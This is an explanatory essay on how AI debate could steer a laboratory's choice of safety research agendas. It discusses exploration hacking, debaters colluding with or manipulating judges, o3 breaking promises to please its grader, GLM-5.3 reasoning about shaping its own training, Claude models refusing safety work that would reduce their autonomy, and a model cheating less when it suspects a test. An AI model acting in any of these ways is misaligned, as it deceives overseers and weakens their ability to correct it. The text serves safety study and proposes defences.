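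### Why an opponent should protect the judge

Debate protects against steering mainly by making one debater's loss the other's gain. If the debater for option A leaves out an unfavourable result, the debater for option B can win by mentioning it. This should work even if both debaters are copies of a model that prefers A, because the copy arguing for B earns a reward only when B wins. Training should therefore teach it to make the best case for B.

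The objection is that reinforcement learning strengthens only the behaviour a model tries. Suppose the model would make its best argument for B once in 10,000 debates, and it trains on 5,000 debates where that argument is relevant. It has only about a 39% chance of using the argument even once, and a single win may not change its behaviour much. The model may not think of the argument. It may also hold the argument back so that training doesn't reinforce it, which researchers call exploration hacking.

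A developer can't detect this from average win rates. When a model debates itself, one copy wins and the other loses, so the model wins exactly half the time however weakly it argues for B. The developer has to find out whether the model could have made a better case for B.

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, the full version of UK AISI's plan, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues call for an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the debaters are not giving up much reward by leaving strategies untried. Buhl, who posts online as Marie_DB, explained how this would help against collusion. A debater that deliberately ignores a flaw in its opponent's argument could earn more by pointing it out, so evidence that no such gains remain is also evidence against collusion.

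UK AISI listed six early ideas for getting this evidence:

- Train a model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring.
- Sample many answers from a trusted model, and use the best ones to estimate what the debaters should be able to find.
- Freeze one debater and keep training the other against it. If the frozen debater's reward barely falls, it was probably already playing close to its best.
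- Use interpretability to work out why training stopped improving the debaters.
- Analyse the model's weights for signs that some additional training data would raise its reward unusually fast.
- Build models that hold back on purpose, and find out which training methods overcome this.

UK AISI did not know how to get a robust guarantee when it published the plan in 2025, and Marie_DB wrote that it was too early to say whether any of the ideas would work. Jang, Falck and colleagues have since concluded in *Exploration Hacking* (2026) that exploration hacking is a possible problem for sufficiently capable models, and that monitoring can detect simple forms of it.

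A commenter on UK AISI's post doubted that a complete guarantee was achievable. Such a guarantee would have to show that a model reveals anything it knows that people could check, even something as hard to guess as a password. The commenter thought this might be almost as hard as aligning the model, and also expected debaters to keep improving with more training, so that a developer could never tell when they had reached their best. These objections are strongest against a worst-case guarantee. A partial check, such as training against a frozen debater, could still catch a model that routinely argues badly for one agenda.

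For research agendas, the quality of the judge is a bigger limitation. UK AISI noted that exploration is much more useful when the developer can trust the reward. Debaters that have tried every strategy will also have found the judge's weaknesses, so an exploration guarantee does not protect against persuasion unrelated to the truth.

Another commenter expected two superhuman debaters to end up in a contest to manipulate the judge. Marie_DB thought honesty had a better chance when a debate narrows to one claim, because a debater can then lose over a single inconsistency, but was unsure whether this would work. Marie_DB also worried that debaters might collude with an AI judge. One option is to use a much less capable model as the judge, which might be unable to hold back strategically but may also be easier to mislead.

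### Evidence on persuasion

AI systems can change people's minds in conversation, though the largest experiments are about politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in the UK talk with 19 models about 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade raised its persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and changing its instructions raised it by as much as 27%. Where these methods increased persuasiveness, they also made the models' claims less accurate.

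In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion on quiz questions with known answers. A language model was better than paid human persuaders at moving people towards both right and wrong answers.

People in these experiments heard only one side, as in consultancy. In Khan and colleagues' debates, more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, but those debaters could quote a story that contained the answer. The political and quiz experiments used members of the public, and heads of research may be harder to persuade about a subject they know well. No published experiment appears to have tested whether debaters trained to be persuasive can change which agenda experienced researchers choose.

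### Evidence on models that think about their training

A model that does what its developers intend is hard to tell apart from one that tries to score well with its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs in training, because both behave well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by giving copies of a model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing a task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents swapped what the grader rewards and what the leadership wants.

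Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. In a late version of OpenAI's o3, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing broke its promise 87% of the time, and the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty broke it 9% of the time. In an earlier version from the same training run, the rates were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also sided more with the grader, even on trivial matters such as which quotation marks to use.

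A debater like the late version would argue for whatever it believed the judge rewarded. The laboratory's agenda would then drift towards the judge's existing preferences, including any the judge would reject on reflection. For example, if the model believed that the head of research liked benchmark gains, it might promise them in every proposal.

The experiment is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to its grader, but only indirect evidence about debate. The versions of o3 had no safety training, the tasks involved coding, and the beliefs came from false documents. Højmark and colleagues also did not test whether the model preferred any line of research.

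Some models also reason about how training will change them. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, unprompted, that a bad action now could be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later. They found this in transcripts of ordinary tests that did not mention training. They suspect it came from reasoning about graders during reinforcement learning.

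A debater that reasons this way could use a debate over training methods to influence its successors. There is no evidence that GLM-5.3 has done so. The transcripts did not come from debates about research, and the model appeared to think the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman warn that similar reasoning could also preserve bad goals.

### Do models prefer some safety agendas?

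No published study appears to have measured which safety agendas AI models prefer. TASTE comes closest, but it compared individual proposals, so it doesn't show whether a model favours, say, interpretability over deception tests.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested how GPT-5 and three Claude models respond when asked to help with safety research, using simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company. It found no sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to help. The models often objected to research that would reduce models' autonomy or contribute directly to their own training or deployment.

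If a laboratory relied on such assistants, it might do less of this research without anyone deciding to. But a refusal is easy to see, and a person can do the work or assign it to another model. Souly and colleagues also chose safety topics that had drawn unusual behaviour from earlier versions, so models may refuse less often in ordinary research. They warn that their tests could miss a model that sabotages research only when it is confident it won't be caught.

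Their design suggests a way to measure a model's preferences between agendas. In some scenarios the research would change the model being tested, and in others it would change a different model. A laboratory could ask a model to choose between two agendas and vary only which model the research would change. If the model chose an agenda less often when it would be the one changed, its choice would depend on something other than the agenda's merits. The laboratory would also have to vary the wording and order of the descriptions, since both can affect a model's answers.

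### Safeguards and what they cost

People can draw up the list of options themselves. This prevents an AI system from leaving an agenda out, but people may overlook good ideas that the system would have found. A reasonable compromise is to let AI systems add options but not remove any. If the laboratory debates every pair, though, a long list requires many debates.

Using debaters from different developers makes a shared preference less likely but does not rule it out. The agents that Tu and colleagues tested came from several companies and still made similar predictions. One debater may also be more skilled than the other. The laboratory can correct for this by running each debate twice with the sides swapped, which doubles the time judges spend. To use another developer's debater, the laboratory would also have to show unpublished plans to a competitor's model, or run an openly available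 model on its own computers and perhaps accept a weaker debater.

An audit would look for patterns in which agendas win. A long run of wins for interpretability proves little, because interpretability may deserve them. Giving the same choices to debaters from two developers would be more informative. If judges choose interpretability 50% of the time with one pair of debaters and 60% with the other, the laboratory would need about 305 debates with each pair to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At 20 minutes per debate, this would take about 200 hours of human judging. A difference would show that the choice of debaters was affecting the verdicts, but not which verdicts were better.

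Models may also behave differently during an audit. In a small, tentative test, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a task in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line added to the prompt described the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line had little effect on Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. An auditor should therefore rely mainly on records of real debates.

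A laboratory could test the audit by adapting a proposal from Bowkis and colleagues, in which one team has an AI agent hide errors in a body of research and another team looks for them. The first team would instead secretly instruct some debaters to favour one agenda, and the auditors would try to identify it. If the auditors failed, a clean audit of the laboratory's real debates would be weak evidence that those debaters favoured no agenda. Even if the auditors succeeded, they might still miss a preference that arose in training rather than from instructions.

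The laboratory can also reserve money for work that lost the debates. Suppose it has ten teams and assigns one to a dissenting agenda. If the winning agenda is a good one, each team on it produces 8 units of value and the dissenting team produces 6, so the reserve lowers the total from 80 to 78. If the debaters steered the laboratory to a poor agenda, each team on it produces 4 and the dissenting team produces 8, so the reserve raises the total from 40 to 44. With these figures, the reserve is worthwhile if the chance of steering is above one in three.

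That threshold leaves out the value of learning how a rejected option turns out. The reserve offers little protection if the AI system that ran the debates also chooses which rejected work to fund, so the laboratory could leave that choice to researchers who disagreed with the verdict, or draw lots.
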